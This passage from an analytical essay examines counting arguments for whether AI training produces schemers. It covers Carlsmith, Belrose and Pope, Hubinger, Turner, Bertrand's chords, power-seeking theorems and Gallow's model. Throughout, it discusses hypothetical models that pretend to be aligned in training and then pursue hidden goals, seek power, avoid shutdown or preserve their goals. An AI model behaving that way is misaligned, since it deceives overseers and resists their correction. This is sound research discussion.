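But training could also be selective within T. Carlsmith supposes, using a number he says he made up, that there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every non-schemer goal, so a uniform draw would be that many times more likely to pick a schemer. If each step of gradient descent can at least halve the set of remaining goals, 100 extra steps are enough to cancel this ratio. He informally estimates that a very large training run may have more than a million steps.

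The calculation shows that a huge ratio is not decisive if something in training favors non-schemers, but it doesn't establish that anything does. If a schemer and a non-schemer had the same loss and SGD favored neither in any other respect, a million extra steps would not change their relative probability.

Carlsmith describes two ways SGD might favor one kind of model over another. First, one kind might earn more reward. For example, a schemer uses some of its computation to work out how to serve its hidden goal, and a non-schemer could use that computation for the task. Second, SGD might have an inductive bias, a tendency to find some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. One sign of such a bias is that a network sometimes gets every training example right while still doing badly on new ones, then improves on the new ones with further training. Carlsmith thinks the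 extra computation might well put schemers at enough of a disadvantage that training avoids them, and regards this as a key source of hope.

### The strict and the hazy argument

Carlsmith's "strict counting argument" goes directly from the claim that more schemers than non-schemers do well in training to the conclusion that SGD probably selects a schemer. He doesn't rely on it because he isn't sure how to make sense of it. It seems to require that SGD be equally likely to select each model in T, but schemers and non-schemers differ in ways that might affect which model SGD selects.

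Carlsmith compares this to guessing where someone called Bob went to eat. In one version, Bob's town has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and 1 Indian one. The chance that Bob ate Chinese food is about 91% if every restaurant is equally likely, but one in three if every cuisine is equally likely. Bob may also prefer Mexican food, in which case the number of Chinese restaurants matters much less. The number still seems somewhat relevant, and Carlsmith would find it strange to be confident that Bob had not gone to a Chinese restaurant.

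Carlsmith does find the hazy counting argument persuasive. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still get high reward, so the possibility should get substantive weight unless there is a strong additional reason to think training won't select a schemer. The number of ways is a reason to take scheming seriously, but it doesn't give a probability. Carlsmith contrasts this with a model that plays along in training because it wants the laboratory's staff to get pay rises. That is also possible, but it is one peculiar goal, and he wouldn't give it much weight just because nobody had ruled it out.

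He calls the hazy argument unprincipled and informal, and wishes someone would break it into parts that could be examined separately. He also worries that it may feel convincing only because the people around him already talk so much about misalignment. That worry seems fair, because "substantive weight" could mean 2% or 60%, and the argument gives no basis for choosing between them.

### A parody about overfitting

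A network overfits when it does well on its training examples without learning anything that works on new ones. In an attack on Carlsmith's argument, Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, use the same steps to argue that networks always overfit:

1. To do well on new examples, a network must compute a fairly specific function.
2. A network that overfits can do almost anything on new examples.
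3. So there are, in some sense, more networks that overfit than networks that generalise.
4. So, other things being equal, we should expect SGD to select one that overfits.

The conclusion is false, but researchers commonly believed it before deep learning became successful. They assumed that a model with more parameters than training examples was bound to overfit. A popular 2006 textbook illustrated the problem with curves. Infinitely many polynomials pass exactly through a given set of points, and almost all of them predict the next point badly.

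Belrose and Pope work through the numbers for a network that Ethan Caballero and colleagues trained to add two four-digit numbers. Each number can be anything from 0 to 9,999, so there are 10,000² = 100,000,000 possible questions. The answer can be anything from 0 to 19,998, which makes 19,999 possible answers. A function assigns one answer to each question, so the number of functions is

19,999^100,000,000 ≈ 10^430,100,828

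The network saw 992 questions in training. Each one fixes one answer and so divides the number of remaining functions by 19,999. That leaves

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) ≈ 10^430,096,561

functions that get every training question right. On a question outside the training set, these functions give each of the 19,999 possible answers equally often. A typical one therefore gets only about 5,000 of the other 100 million questions right, which is 0.005%.

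Belrose and Pope tried to calculate what share of these functions gets more than half of the unseen questions right, but the result was too small for their software. Logarithms give an estimate of about 1 in 10^185,000,000. That still leaves around 10^245,000,000 functions, so this set is also enormous but a tiny share of the whole.

If SGD picked evenly among the functions that fit the training examples, a network trained on 992 example sums would practically never learn to add. Yet trained networks do well on unseen sums. By the same argument, larger networks should generalise worse, because they can compute more of the functions that fit the training examples but fail on other inputs. But Belrose and Pope report that when researchers scale the starting values and step sizes properly, wider networks usually generalise better than narrow ones and never worse. Networks are able to compute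 these bad functions, since researchers have deliberately "poisoned" networks so that they fit the training data and fail on everything else.

Belrose and Pope say the mistake is relying on the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when nothing is known to favour one of them. They reject the principle in general and conclude that neither count is evidence about what SGD will select. They add that an AI's goals are only a way of describing its behaviour, so counting goals is no more reliable than counting functions. They also think the parody works against the hazy argument. Many functions overfit and still do well in training, so by the same reasoning overfitting deserved substantive weight, but it turned out not to happen.

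### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who has made counting arguments for scheming himself, replied that the parody should instead count the programs or parameter settings that produce a function, and that a simple function has far more of these than a complicated one. In his example, a set of data points lies on a straight line. Only one line passes through them, but a great many programs compute it, because one can pad the shortest program with comments or other material that doesn't affect the output.

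Another participant in the discussion gave the example of a network whose memory holds 8 million bits. A lookup table that stores all the training examples might use half of them. The other 4 million bits can take any values, so there are 2^4,000,000 versions of the table. A program that has learned the rule might need only 8,000 bits, leaving 7,992,000 free, so there are 2^7,992,000 versions of it. The versions that have learned the rule outnumber the lookup tables by 2^3,992,000 to one, so by this count, we should expect the network to generalise.

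As with the strings that begin with ten zeros, a solution's share of all possible memories depends only on the number of bits it fixes, and is 2^(−k) for a solution that fixes k bits. Counting programs this way therefore gives more weight to policies with shorter descriptions, as AIXI does with hypotheses.

One can work out how well such a weighting does on the addition problem. In the programming language Python, a function that adds two numbers takes 14 characters, or 112 bits, so it easily fits in 200. There are fewer than 2^201 programs of at most 200 bits, which is about 3 × 10^60. Take any program that gets at least 20% of all sums wrong. The chance that it gets 992 randomly chosen sums right is at most

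0.8^992 ≈ 7 × 10^(−97)

Multiplying the two figures gives an upper limit of about 2 × 10^(−36) on the chance that any of these short, bad programs fits all the training examples. This limit doesn't depend on the number of possible functions. A learner that picks the shortest program consistent with its examples would therefore almost certainly get more than 80% of new sums right.

Belrose and Pope's second parody targets arguments from simplicity. A network that overfits could return the same number for every question outside the training set, which is simpler than adding, so by the parody's reasoning a preference for simplicity should favour overfitting. Carlsmith answered that fitting the training data and then switching to something else doesn't seem simple. The addition problem supports his answer, because a program that behaves differently on the training questions has to recognise them,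 and just specifying which 992 of the 100 million possible questions were in the training set takes about 18,000 bits.

However, a count of programs doesn't predict perfect behaviour. Some programs add correctly except on one pair of numbers. Naming the pair takes about 27 bits and naming a wrong answer takes about 14, so a program with one particular exception is roughly 2^41 times rarer than the program with none. But there are also about 2^41 possible exceptions, so together these programs are about as common as the exception-free program, apart from the few bits needed to encode "except". Nearly all of them would pass any test of realistic length.

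### What a count of programs implies about schemers

Hubinger's correction explains why the parody fails, but it doesn't yet show that schemers are common. Showing that would require comparing the number of programs that scheme with the number that don't.

In a later discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes illustrated how the comparison might go with a program that contains the words "the goal is" followed by some space. Many goals could fill the space, starting with "aardvark" and "abacus", and "helpfulness" is only one of them. One can also say that "the goal is" is shorter than "the goal is helpfulness", and that a program with only the shorter text ends up with whatever random bits come next. Byrnes regards the counting argument and the simplicity argument as two descriptions of the same thing.

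This picture leaves out what scheming itself requires. Let g be the number of bits needed to specify an intended goal, and let m be the number of extra bits that a program needs in order to scheme, such as instructions for noticing when it can safely stop pretending. If nearly all other goals would lead to scheming, the ratio of schemers to models with the intended goal is roughly

2^(g − m)

With g = 30 and m = 10, there are about a million schemers for every model with the intended goal. If m is 50 instead, the ratio is reversed. Nobody knows g or m for a real network, and an error of a few dozen bits changes which kind of model is more common.

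Byrnes would say that m is small in the cases that matter, which involve very capable AIs that can already plan far ahead and understand their own training. Most programs can't do this, but an AI that can needs little extra machinery to deceive. He accepts that deception also takes more computation, because the AI has to keep track of both the truth and its story, and that this is evidence against deception, though perhaps negligible. He also accepts that counting would be negligible evidence for doom if other reasons ruled out scheming.

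The intended goal might also be simple to specify, since selecting a concept the model already represents, such as helpfulness, could take far fewer bits than describing it from scratch. But the model represents many unintended concepts too.

### Whether any of this applies to neural networks

Hubinger's appeal to programs drew on Solomonoff induction, the uncomputable learning method from which AIXI takes its weights. Belrose denied that Solomonoff induction is a useful model of deep learning, which adjusts the parameters of one fixed network rather than searching through programs.

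She also objected to calling the method a count. It can't weight infinitely many programs equally, so it favours short ones, which she saw as a substantive assumption about what is likely. Hubinger answered that the rule follows from treating each bit of a program as a fair coin toss. Belrose knew the derivation and still saw a strong bias toward short programs. She seems right that this is an assumption. Tossing a fair coin for each bit of a program correctly predicts that networks learn to add, and rolling a fair die for each answer wrongly predicts that they don't, but neither procedure is neutral.

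Hubinger said his criticism didn't depend on Solomonoff induction, which he had used only because it is easy to reason about. He would prefer to count over the actual parameter settings of neural networks, but he doesn't think anyone understands networks well enough to do it properly. Belrose suggested using the distribution from which developers draw a network's starting values, which has a mathematical literature. She said she had never seen a counting argument for scheming in those terms. Hubinger agreed that this was the right sort of argument, but added that it is hard to draw conclusions about something like deception from such low-level properties.

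By the end, Hubinger and Belrose disagreed less than their tone suggests. Both reject a uniform draw over functions, and neither claims to have counted parameter settings to find how common schemers are. Hubinger thinks that counting arguments are a sound way to reason and that plausible weightings mostly favour deception. Belrose sees no reason to single out scheming until somebody does the calculation.

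Alex Turner, an AI researcher who had published theorems about how many goals favour seeking power, took a position close to Belrose's. His March 2024 memo, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, quotes at length from a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay, which he preferred to the published version. In the memo, Turner says both arguments go wrong by counting functions instead of parameter settings, whereas the published essay attributes the error to the principle of indifference. Turner's diagnosis is easier to defend because it is narrower. It explains what went wrong with addition without requiring anyone to give up the principle everywhere.

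Turner thinks repairing the argument would require estimating the volume of parameter space that leads to scheming. That depends on how many ways a network can implement each function, including the duplicates that come from swapping its internal units. He doubts that Hubinger's earlier arguments did this. In one talk, Hubinger had said there is essentially only one model with exactly the right goals built in, and many more of other kinds. That makes sense as a count of functions, but many parameter settings produce any given function a network can compute. Hubinger replied that he had been simplifying for a talk and had never meant to count functions.

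Turner and Carlsmith could both be right, because Carlsmith's argument is largely about systems that Turner excludes. Turner writes that the counting arguments provide roughly no evidence that scaling up language models, with light training on human feedback, will produce schemers. He doesn't claim that scheming is impossible, and he excludes systems that developers deliberately train to act as autonomous agents. Carlsmith, in his reply to Belrose and Pope, asks readers to imagine a superintelligent model that has just been trained on a wide range of long tasks, understands its situation very well, and is pursuing some goal.

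### Whether success with overfitting says anything about scheming

Carlsmith replied to the parody by extending the example about Bob. Suppose the town also has 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and 1 escape room. A hazy count would have made the cinema a serious possibility for Bob's afternoon, but it turns out that he played golf because he likes it. It isn't clear that this should much change anyone's guess about his dinner. An argument that tries to allow for ignorance will often give a lot of weight to things that turn out false. Carlsmith thinks it would have been quite reasonable to take overfitting seriously before anyone ran the experiments.

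Evidence about Bob's tastes in food would change the guess. Similarly, the absence of overfitting would be evidence against scheming if it revealed a bias in SGD that also counts against schemers. Carlsmith asks what that bias could be. A bias towards models that behave consistently in training and afterwards wouldn't count against schemers, because a schemer pursues the same goal throughout. Some people argue that a bias towards simplicity would favour schemers, because they can have simpler goals. Belrose and Pope suggest another candidate, which is that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it has an opportunity. Carlsmith finds this sort of evidence far more interesting than the merits of counting, and says it could quickly outweigh whatever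 a count suggests.

Another difference is that testing on held-out examples reveals overfitting but not scheming. A network that overfits does badly on new examples of the same kind, whereas a schemer does well on them as part of its strategy. The guarantee about addition is similarly limited to new sums drawn in the same way as the training sums, and a chance to seize power is not drawn in the same way as a training task. The successes that Belrose and Pope cite could all have occurred even if capable enough models scheme.

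Belrose and Pope also write that deep learning is strongly biased toward networks that generalise the way humans want, because otherwise it would have no economic use. Critics answered that this is partly because developers intervene. When a network generalises badly, they look at the mistakes, collect different data and train it again. Another critic said that researchers worked hard to find techniques that prevent overfitting, so their success doesn't show that it was wrong to expect overfitting. That critic is only partly right, since large networks generalise far better than the older theory allowed. But repeated correction depends on developers seeing the failure, and a schemer would try to prevent that.

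The parody is a stronger objection to counting arguments about unintended goals that a model doesn't try to hide. One such argument is that many goals fit the training data, so training will probably instil a wrong one. A reviewer of Belrose and Pope's essay pointed out that when researchers moved the coin in just a couple of percent of CoinRun's training levels, the AI learned to go for the coin rather than follow any of the astronomical number of strange rules that also fit those levels. Another participant maintained that, under any reasonable weighting, the ways of generalising badly still vastly outnumber the good ones. The reviewer asked why that wouldn't also rule out speech synthesis, or chatbots that follow instructions in languages absent from their instruction training.

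The parody therefore refutes the strict argument wherever that argument assumes that all functions in T, or all goals that fit the training data, are equally likely. For addition, that assumption is wrong by a factor with more than a hundred million digits. The parody weakens the hazy argument less, because the hazy argument doesn't assume a uniform draw, and it doesn't affect Hubinger's weighted count, which also predicts generalisation. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting one argument for scheming doesn't show that scheming is unlikely, so the parody can't support a figure that low without their separate claims about what SGD favours.

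*Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a post from May 2026, argues that counts provide some evidence, but less of it the further they are from how developers really train these systems. In the discussion below the post, a critic argues that some of the possible parameter settings of a gigantic network would give a superintelligence, but only a vanishing fraction of those would be friendly unless someone built a lot of very specific information into the weighting. The author replies that hardly any of the DNA sequences that would produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one with legs, since most would produce blobs of brain tissue. Yet it isn't hard to set up a selection process that reliably produces legs. The author doesn't claim to know whether it is as easy to set up a process that reliably produces AIs that don't kill us.

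## Why the result depends on how possibilities are counted

Counting functions and counting programs lead to opposite predictions about addition, although both spread probability evenly, the first over answers and the second over bits. The usual justification for an even spread is the principle of indifference, which gives each of n rival possibilities a probability of 1/n if the evidence favours none of them. For a quantity that can take any value in a range, the principle gives equal probability to intervals of equal length. But people can usually describe the same situation with different lists of possibilities or different quantities, and the principle can then give conflicting probabilities.

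### Bertrand's chords

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand gave the standard example in *Calcul des probabilités* (1889). An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circle. Someone then draws a random chord, which is a straight line between two points on the circle. Bertrand asked how likely the chord is to be longer than a side of the triangle.

If the circle has radius r, a chord is longer than a side exactly when it passes within r/2 of the centre. There are at least three ways to draw one at random:

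- Pick two endpoints on the circle. Turn the triangle so that one corner sits at the first endpoint. The corners cut the circle into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side only if the second endpoint lands on the arc opposite the first. The chance is 1/3.
- Pick a radius, then a point on it, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. The chord is longer than a side if the point is in the inner half of the radius. The chance is 1/2.
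- Pick a point anywhere inside the circle and draw the chord that has it as its midpoint. The point must fall inside a smaller circle of radius r/2, which has a quarter of the area. The chance is 1/4.

Each method chooses a different quantity uniformly: a position on the circumference, a distance from the centre, or a position in the disc. Choosing one of these uniformly does not choose the others uniformly. For example, the outermost and innermost tenths of the radius each contain 10% of the possible distances, but the outermost contains 19% of the disc's area and the innermost only 1%. Chords farther from the centre are shorter, so choosing midpoints uniformly in the disc produces many more short chords than choosing distances uniformly.

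| What is uniform | Chance of passing within x of the centre | x = r/2 | x = r/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoints | (2/π) arcsin(x/r) | 1/3 | about 1 in 1,600 |
| Distance from the centre | x/r | 1/2 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Midpoint | (x/r)² | 1/4 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The answers to Bertrand's question differ by at most a factor of two, but the probabilities that a chord passes within a thousandth of a radius of the centre differ by a factor of up to a thousand. The choice of measure can therefore matter far more for a rare property than for a common one, which is a problem for anyone estimating the share of aligned policies this way.

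In *The Well-Posed Problem*, Edwin Jaynes (1973) argued that Bertrand's question has one right answer. The question specifies neither the circle's size nor its exact position, so Jaynes reasoned that the chords should follow the same pattern in a slightly smaller circle, or in one a little to the side. Only the second method meets this condition, so the answer is 1/2. This answer applies when someone tosses straws onto a floor without being able to aim, but someone who could aim at the centre would get more long chords. Developers try to aim when they train an AI, so a similar argument about policies would need a symmetry that training doesn't break.

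Roger White (2010), in *Evidential Symmetry and Mushy Credence*, gave another defence of the principle of indifference, using Bas van Fraassen's example of a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. A side of at most half a foot means a volume of at most an eighth of a cubic foot. Suppose our evidence is balanced between the shorter and longer halves of the range of lengths, and also between any two equal intervals of volume. Then the evidence for the first eighth of the volumes is equal to the evidence for the second eighth, and also to the evidence for the other seven eighths together. This is absurd even if we assign no probabilities, so White concludes that the mistake is in judging the evidence to be balanced, not in the principle. This seems right, but it doesn't help someone who counts goals, because they would still have to show that the evidence is balanced between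 the goals on their list.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope say that the principle of indifference seems plausible only because people think of coins and dice, which humans chose or built to make each result equally likely. The principle fails even for a die if we count every orientation as a possibility, because the die would then often land balanced on a corner, which almost never happens. It also fails if we count only two possibilities, that an event happens or that it doesn't, because every event would then have a 50% chance.

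### Huemer's restriction

The philosopher Michael Huemer proposes a fix in *Paradox Lost*, a book Belrose and Pope quote. If one variable explains another, he would apply indifference only to the explanatory variable and derive the other's probabilities from it. Applying this rule requires knowing something about how the factory works. If it sets a saw to a certain length, length explains volume, so one should spread probability evenly over lengths. If it pours a certain amount of metal into an adjustable mould, volume explains length, so one should spread probability evenly over volumes instead.

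Huemer's restriction could defend the counting argument for scheming against the parody about overfitting. If an AI's goal explains its behaviour, the restriction lets us count goals but not behaviours, so the parody no longer matches the argument. Carlsmith notes that some analyses of scheming treat a model as having a "goal slot" and a separate "goal-achieving engine". Changing the goal in the slot would redirect all the model's skills to the new goal. Belrose and Pope use the term "goal realism" for the view that goals are basic in this way. They prefer goal reductionism, the view that an AI learns many habits that different contexts activate, and that its "goal" is a label people may use to summarise the resulting behaviour.

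Some systems clearly fit the realist description. A satellite navigator, for example, has a slot for the destination, and the same route-finding program works for any address. Whether a trained neural network works this way is an empirical question, and Belrose and Pope give several reasons to doubt that it does.

The first concerns efficiency. They quote Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, who points out that an engine that can pursue any goal has to keep information that is useless for its current one. Training a whole network for one task usually works better than assembling it from reusable parts. This is a good reason not to expect a perfectly general engine. But chatbots take on a new task with nearly every instruction, so developers reward a lot of flexibility. A model could also have a flexible engine for instructed tasks without a slot for a lasting goal of its own.

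Belrose and Pope also argue that an explicit internal objective might not describe what a system does. They imagine a hospital planner in which a language model proposes N operation plans, a classifier estimates how likely each is to end in a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest score. If N is very large, they expect the chosen plan to exploit the classifier's quirks, for example by having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. They don't expect it to involve blackmail or hacking, because training on past medical plans wouldn't lead the classifier to give such plans extreme scores. The example shows that a system can contain an objective without pursuing it cleverly. But this result depends on the classifier scoring features of the plan's text. A system that predicted each plan's consequences and scored those might behave very differently.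 Belrose and Pope concede that real internal search would look different from their example, but expect the core dynamics to be similar.

Belrose and Pope's third argument responds to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who observed that natural selection can't distinguish a frog that aims at flies from one that aims at small black dots, since these are usually the same things in a frog's habitat. Fodor thought this was a problem for the theory of natural selection. Following the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, Belrose and Pope reply that a frog has no inner goal precise enough to distinguish flies from small black dots, and that evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in situations they are likely to meet.

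That answer works for a frog that stays in its pond, where both descriptions predict the same behaviour. People worry about AI because a model may meet situations unlike those in training, where the two descriptions predict different behaviour. A reductionist can describe the CoinRun failure without mentioning goals. Belrose and Pope also argue that behaviour is more basic than goals, because a goal can't change without some change in behaviour in some possible situation. But the possible situations include those that never came up in training, and the dispute is about what a model will do in them. Reductionism therefore gives no reason to expect good behaviour in those situations unless it is combined with a claim about how networks generalise.

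Neither view gives much support to counting goals. Even if a network has a goal slot, some process put a goal in it. The navigator's destination is a real part of the program, but nobody would estimate where a driver is going by treating every address on Earth as equally likely. In a neural network, the parameters explain both goals and behaviour, and the starting values, the data and the training algorithm explain the parameters, so applying Huemer's rule consistently leads back to the training process. Developers draw the starting values from a distribution they chose, so they don't need a principle of indifference to supply one.

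### Whether nearly all measures agree

Even if all this is right, the choice of measure would hardly matter if aligned goals were rare under almost any of them. People discussing *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* in 2026 disagreed mainly about whether this is so. The post uses Bertrand's problem to argue that "random" means nothing until the sampling method is specified. It compares describing a complex mind by its goals to projecting the globe onto a flat map. This could distort the share of friendly goals, just as a Mercator map makes Greenland look almost as large as Africa.

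A critic replied that this only moves the problem up a level, because there are many possible measures over the space of minds, and almost none of them give much weight to minds that value human happiness. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments. Saying that "almost none" of the measures favour friendly minds requires a measure over measures, and the same objection applies to that measure.

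In the critic's better argument, AIXI, the ideal reasoner, is given goals by drawing random strings of bits, with more weight on shorter ones. The critic would bet at 999,999 to 1 that the resulting agent doesn't devote itself to building anime catgirls. Somebody would have to put a lot of specific information into the weighting to make the catgirl goal likely. The author accepted the gist of this but denied that there is one privileged way to encode goals.

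Part of the critic's point holds under any measure, so it needs no measure over measures. Probabilities add up to one, so at most ten mutually exclusive goals can each have a 10% chance or more. If there are a million possible goals, nearly all of them must be improbable. But the acceptable set may contain a great many goals, which could together be probable even if each one is improbable. This also doesn't determine which few goals are probable. Developers train language models on human writing and then on human judgements of their answers, and this specific information could make some goals more probable than others.

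The critic agrees that training matters this much. To illustrate, the critic put the chance of being friendly at about 1 in 10^9,999 for a random network that happens to be superintelligent, roughly 20% for one that developers build from a language model, and perhaps 50% after further training. The critic said these were the first numbers that came to mind. Still, the estimate depends almost entirely on beliefs about training. The author makes the same point about selection in replying that few possible DNA sequences produce legs, yet legs are common among animals.

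### The power-seeking theorems

Another way around the problem is to prove a result that holds for most goals without saying how likely each goal is. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, a companion to his orthogonality thesis, is that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same means, such as survival and resources. If that is right, many unintended goals could lead to the same dangerous behaviour. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of this thesis for Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds with a list of states, a list of actions and a rule for where each action leads. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

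Suppose a robot stands at a fork. If it goes left, it shuts down for good. If it goes right, it can then settle permanently at either a dock or a window. It wants the highest average reward in the long run, so only its final state matters. Let the three final states have rewards of 10, 4 and 1, in some order. There are six possible orders:

| Shutdown | Dock | Window | Optimal first move |
|---|---|---|---|
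| 10 | 4 | 1 | Left |
| 10 | 1 | 4 | Left |
| 4 | 10 | 1 | Right |
| 1 | 10 | 4 | Right |
| 4 | 1 | 10 | Right |
| 1 | 4 | 10 | Right |

Going right is optimal in four of the six orders. The result would be the same for any three different numbers. With 1,000 permanent alternatives to shutdown, avoiding shutdown would be optimal in 1,000 of every 1,001 orders.

The proof relies on swapping rewards. If shutdown has the highest reward in some order, exchanging its reward with the dock's gives the dock the highest reward and makes going right optimal. Each order that makes left optimal can therefore be paired with a different one that makes right optimal, so left can't be optimal in a majority of orders. Because going right also makes the window available, some orders that make right optimal are left unpaired. Turner and colleagues generalise this to any environment where the options after one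 action contain a copy of the options after another. In Pac-Man, for example, running into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of final states within reach. For most permutations of any reward function, it is optimal in the long run not to die straight away.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines a state's power as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over a range of reward functions and excluding the reward for the current state. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, a dead end has power 1/2, and a free choice between two permanent states has power 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. Leading to a state with more power does not, by definition, make an action more likely to be optimal. In one of the paper's examples, one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, but the second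 action is optimal for two thirds of reward functions because the extra option at the first state is usually not worth the detour.

The theorem requires no assumption about whether rewards of 10, 4 and 1 are more likely than 9, 8 and 0. But it still gives equal weight to the six orders, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. If designers want a robot that lets people switch it off, they might make each of the first two rows ten times as likely as each of the others. The robot would then go left with probability 20/24, or about 83%. Turner and colleagues say that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage a harmful pursuit of power.

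The theorem also doesn't describe trained policies. It covers optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe, and Turner and colleagues note that learned policies are rarely optimal. They write that their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power, and that nobody yet has a formal account of when seeking power in their sense takes it away from others. A trained policy's goal can also differ from its reward function. The theorem assumes a policy that is optimal for its reward function in every situation, whereas the CoinRun AI did well in training and then ignored the coin. Developers train on one reward function, so counting its permutations matters only if the goals that training leaves open are spread over something like those permutations.

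*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), which Turner also worked on, drops the requirement that the decision-maker be optimal. It requires only that changing some input, such as the utility function, can redirect the decision-maker's choice. In a toy case, the decision-maker chooses A if given the number 1 and B if given any number from 2 to 6. Swapping 1 for any other number changes the choice from A to B, so five of the six numbers lead to B. The theorem doesn't cover a decision-maker that always chooses A, because no input redirects it. Dropping optimality brings the result closer to real systems, but the tendency is still measured as a share of inputs, with each input weighted equally. Turner has since described both papers as irrelevant counting arguments.

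The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised the whole approach. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he argues that the leading theorems face five challenges. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he argues that no leading defence of instrumental convergence establishes a version strong enough to support the argument that power-seeking AI will disempower humanity.

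### Gallow's random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow grants the pessimists' assumption of a random draw and examines what follows for an imaginary superintelligence called Sia. He first separates the claim that power could be useful to Sia from the claim that it would be worth seeking, which people often confuse. For example, a billion dollars would help most people get what they want, but most people don't try to become billionaires, because it would take a lot of time and they might fail.

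Gallow assigns a random number to each way the world could turn out, representing how much Sia wants it. The numbers are independent, and each comes from a distribution that is symmetric around the same average. Sia then chooses the action with the highest expected value. In a single choice between any two actions, she is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more actions, or a series of choices, Gallow finds three biases.

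One bias is toward actions that leave less to chance. The expected value of an uncertain action is an average over many worlds, so it tends to be middling and is less likely to be the highest. If Sia's desires follow a normal distribution with the same spread for every world, the expected value of an action equally likely to lead to any of four worlds has half the spread it has for an action certain to lead to one. The effect can be mild. In Gallow's example with three actions, Sia's chances of choosing them are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

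Another bias is toward keeping options open, as in the theorems. At the robot's fork, Sia would compare shutdown with the dock or the window, whichever she liked better. If her desires for all three follow the same distribution, she turns right two times in three. The third bias, toward keeping her present desires, works in much the same way. If she keeps them, she can later choose whichever of two outcomes she now prefers, but if she changes them, she will choose according to her new desires. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Helena Ward and Jen Semler deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow's claim is more modest, since it concerns only what random desires make more likely.

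An agent that tends to keep its options open may still risk its life. Gallow imagines that Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which she faces the same choice again if she survives. If there are at most five rounds, she has six possible plans: take the safe option in one of the five rounds, or play every time. Five of the six begin with Russian roulette, so if she is equally likely to commit to any plan, she will probably play. It is also unclear whether killing everyone would give Sia more choices, since other people create many of the decisions an agent faces. And even if one choice is more likely than each alternative, it may still be unlikely. People asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either. Gallow concludes that these biases "at best weakly support" the view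 that superintelligence would probably bring catastrophe.

The result may depend heavily on the assumption that Sia's desires are independent, so that learning how much she likes one world tells us nothing about how much she likes another. An agent that wants paperclips is different, because it would value two worlds almost equally if they differed by one paperclip. Resources are most useful to agents whose desires have some pattern, such as wanting more of something. Gallow's draw almost never produces such an agent, so it may understate how often agents would seek resources. Gallow chose the most natural distribution available and, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, asked readers who questioned it which one they would use instead. It is fair to ask this of anyone who says that "most" goals lead to power-seeking, but it doesn't show that Gallow's distribution is the right one, and a different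 one could give a larger or smaller bias.

### If no measure is privileged

One response, known as imprecise probability, is to keep every measure that seems reasonable and report the range of answers instead of a single number. For Bertrand's chord, the three methods give a range from 1/4 to 1/2, which is still informative. For a trained network, the range may be useless. In the addition example, the answer was near zero when counting functions and near one when counting programs, and nobody has a principled list of reasonable measures for alignment.

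The 2026 post's author leans towards this view. The critic objected by proposing a bet in which you win a billion dollars if superintelligence doesn't kill everyone and pay one cent if it does. Refusing seems absurd, and the critic argued that accepting implies a probability. But accepting implies only that you put the chance of survival above about 1 in 100 billion. Somebody whose range runs from 1% to 99% can accept without having a view on where in that range the truth lies. The author similarly reported being reluctant to bet near even odds and more willing further away from them.

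White raises a harder problem for imprecise probability. Suppose you have no idea whether some claim is true, so your probability for it is the whole range from 0 to 1. A friend who knows the answer paints over both sides of a fair coin so that you can't tell which is heads. The friend then writes the claim on one side and its denial on the other, putting the true one on heads. You see the coin land with the claim face up. You now know that the claim is true if and only if the coin landed heads, so you must give both the same probability. Either you become completely unsure whether a fair coin landed heads, or you give the claim a probability of one half even though you seem to have learned nothing relevant to it. Defenders of imprecise probability have to accept one of these results or show what is wrong with the argument.

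The alternative is to keep a probability but treat the count behind it as weak evidence that better evidence can outweigh. The critic compared a counting argument to an irregular, growing mole, which may not be cancer but is more worrying than a mole without those features. Another participant pointed out that people who start with different versions of Bertrand's problem would still come to agree about a particular chord if they had enough data on it.

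How quickly two people come to agree depends on how extreme their starting probabilities are. Suppose one person gives a model a 1 in 2 chance of being acceptable and another gives it 1 in 1,024. Both then see evidence that is a million times more likely if the model is acceptable than if it isn't, or about 20 bits. Both end up more than 99.8% confident that the model is acceptable. Someone who started at 1 in 10^9,999 would need about 33,000 bits just to reach even odds. A person who takes such a count literally therefore can't also treat it as weak evidence.

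## Experiments that draw networks at random or measure their volume

Hubinger and Belrose agreed that a counting argument should use the parameter settings of real networks, and Belrose suggested weighting them by the distribution of starting values that developers use. Several groups have estimated such weights for small networks to learn why trained networks do well on new data. They were not studying whether networks scheme, but a count of aligned policies would need similar methods.

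### The volume hypothesis

A network with n parameters is a point in an n-dimensional space, and a set of similar networks is a region with some volume. The volume hypothesis is that training tends to find the kinds of low-error network that fill the most parameter space. On this view, SGD lowers the training error but is otherwise about the same as picking a point at random from the low-error region.

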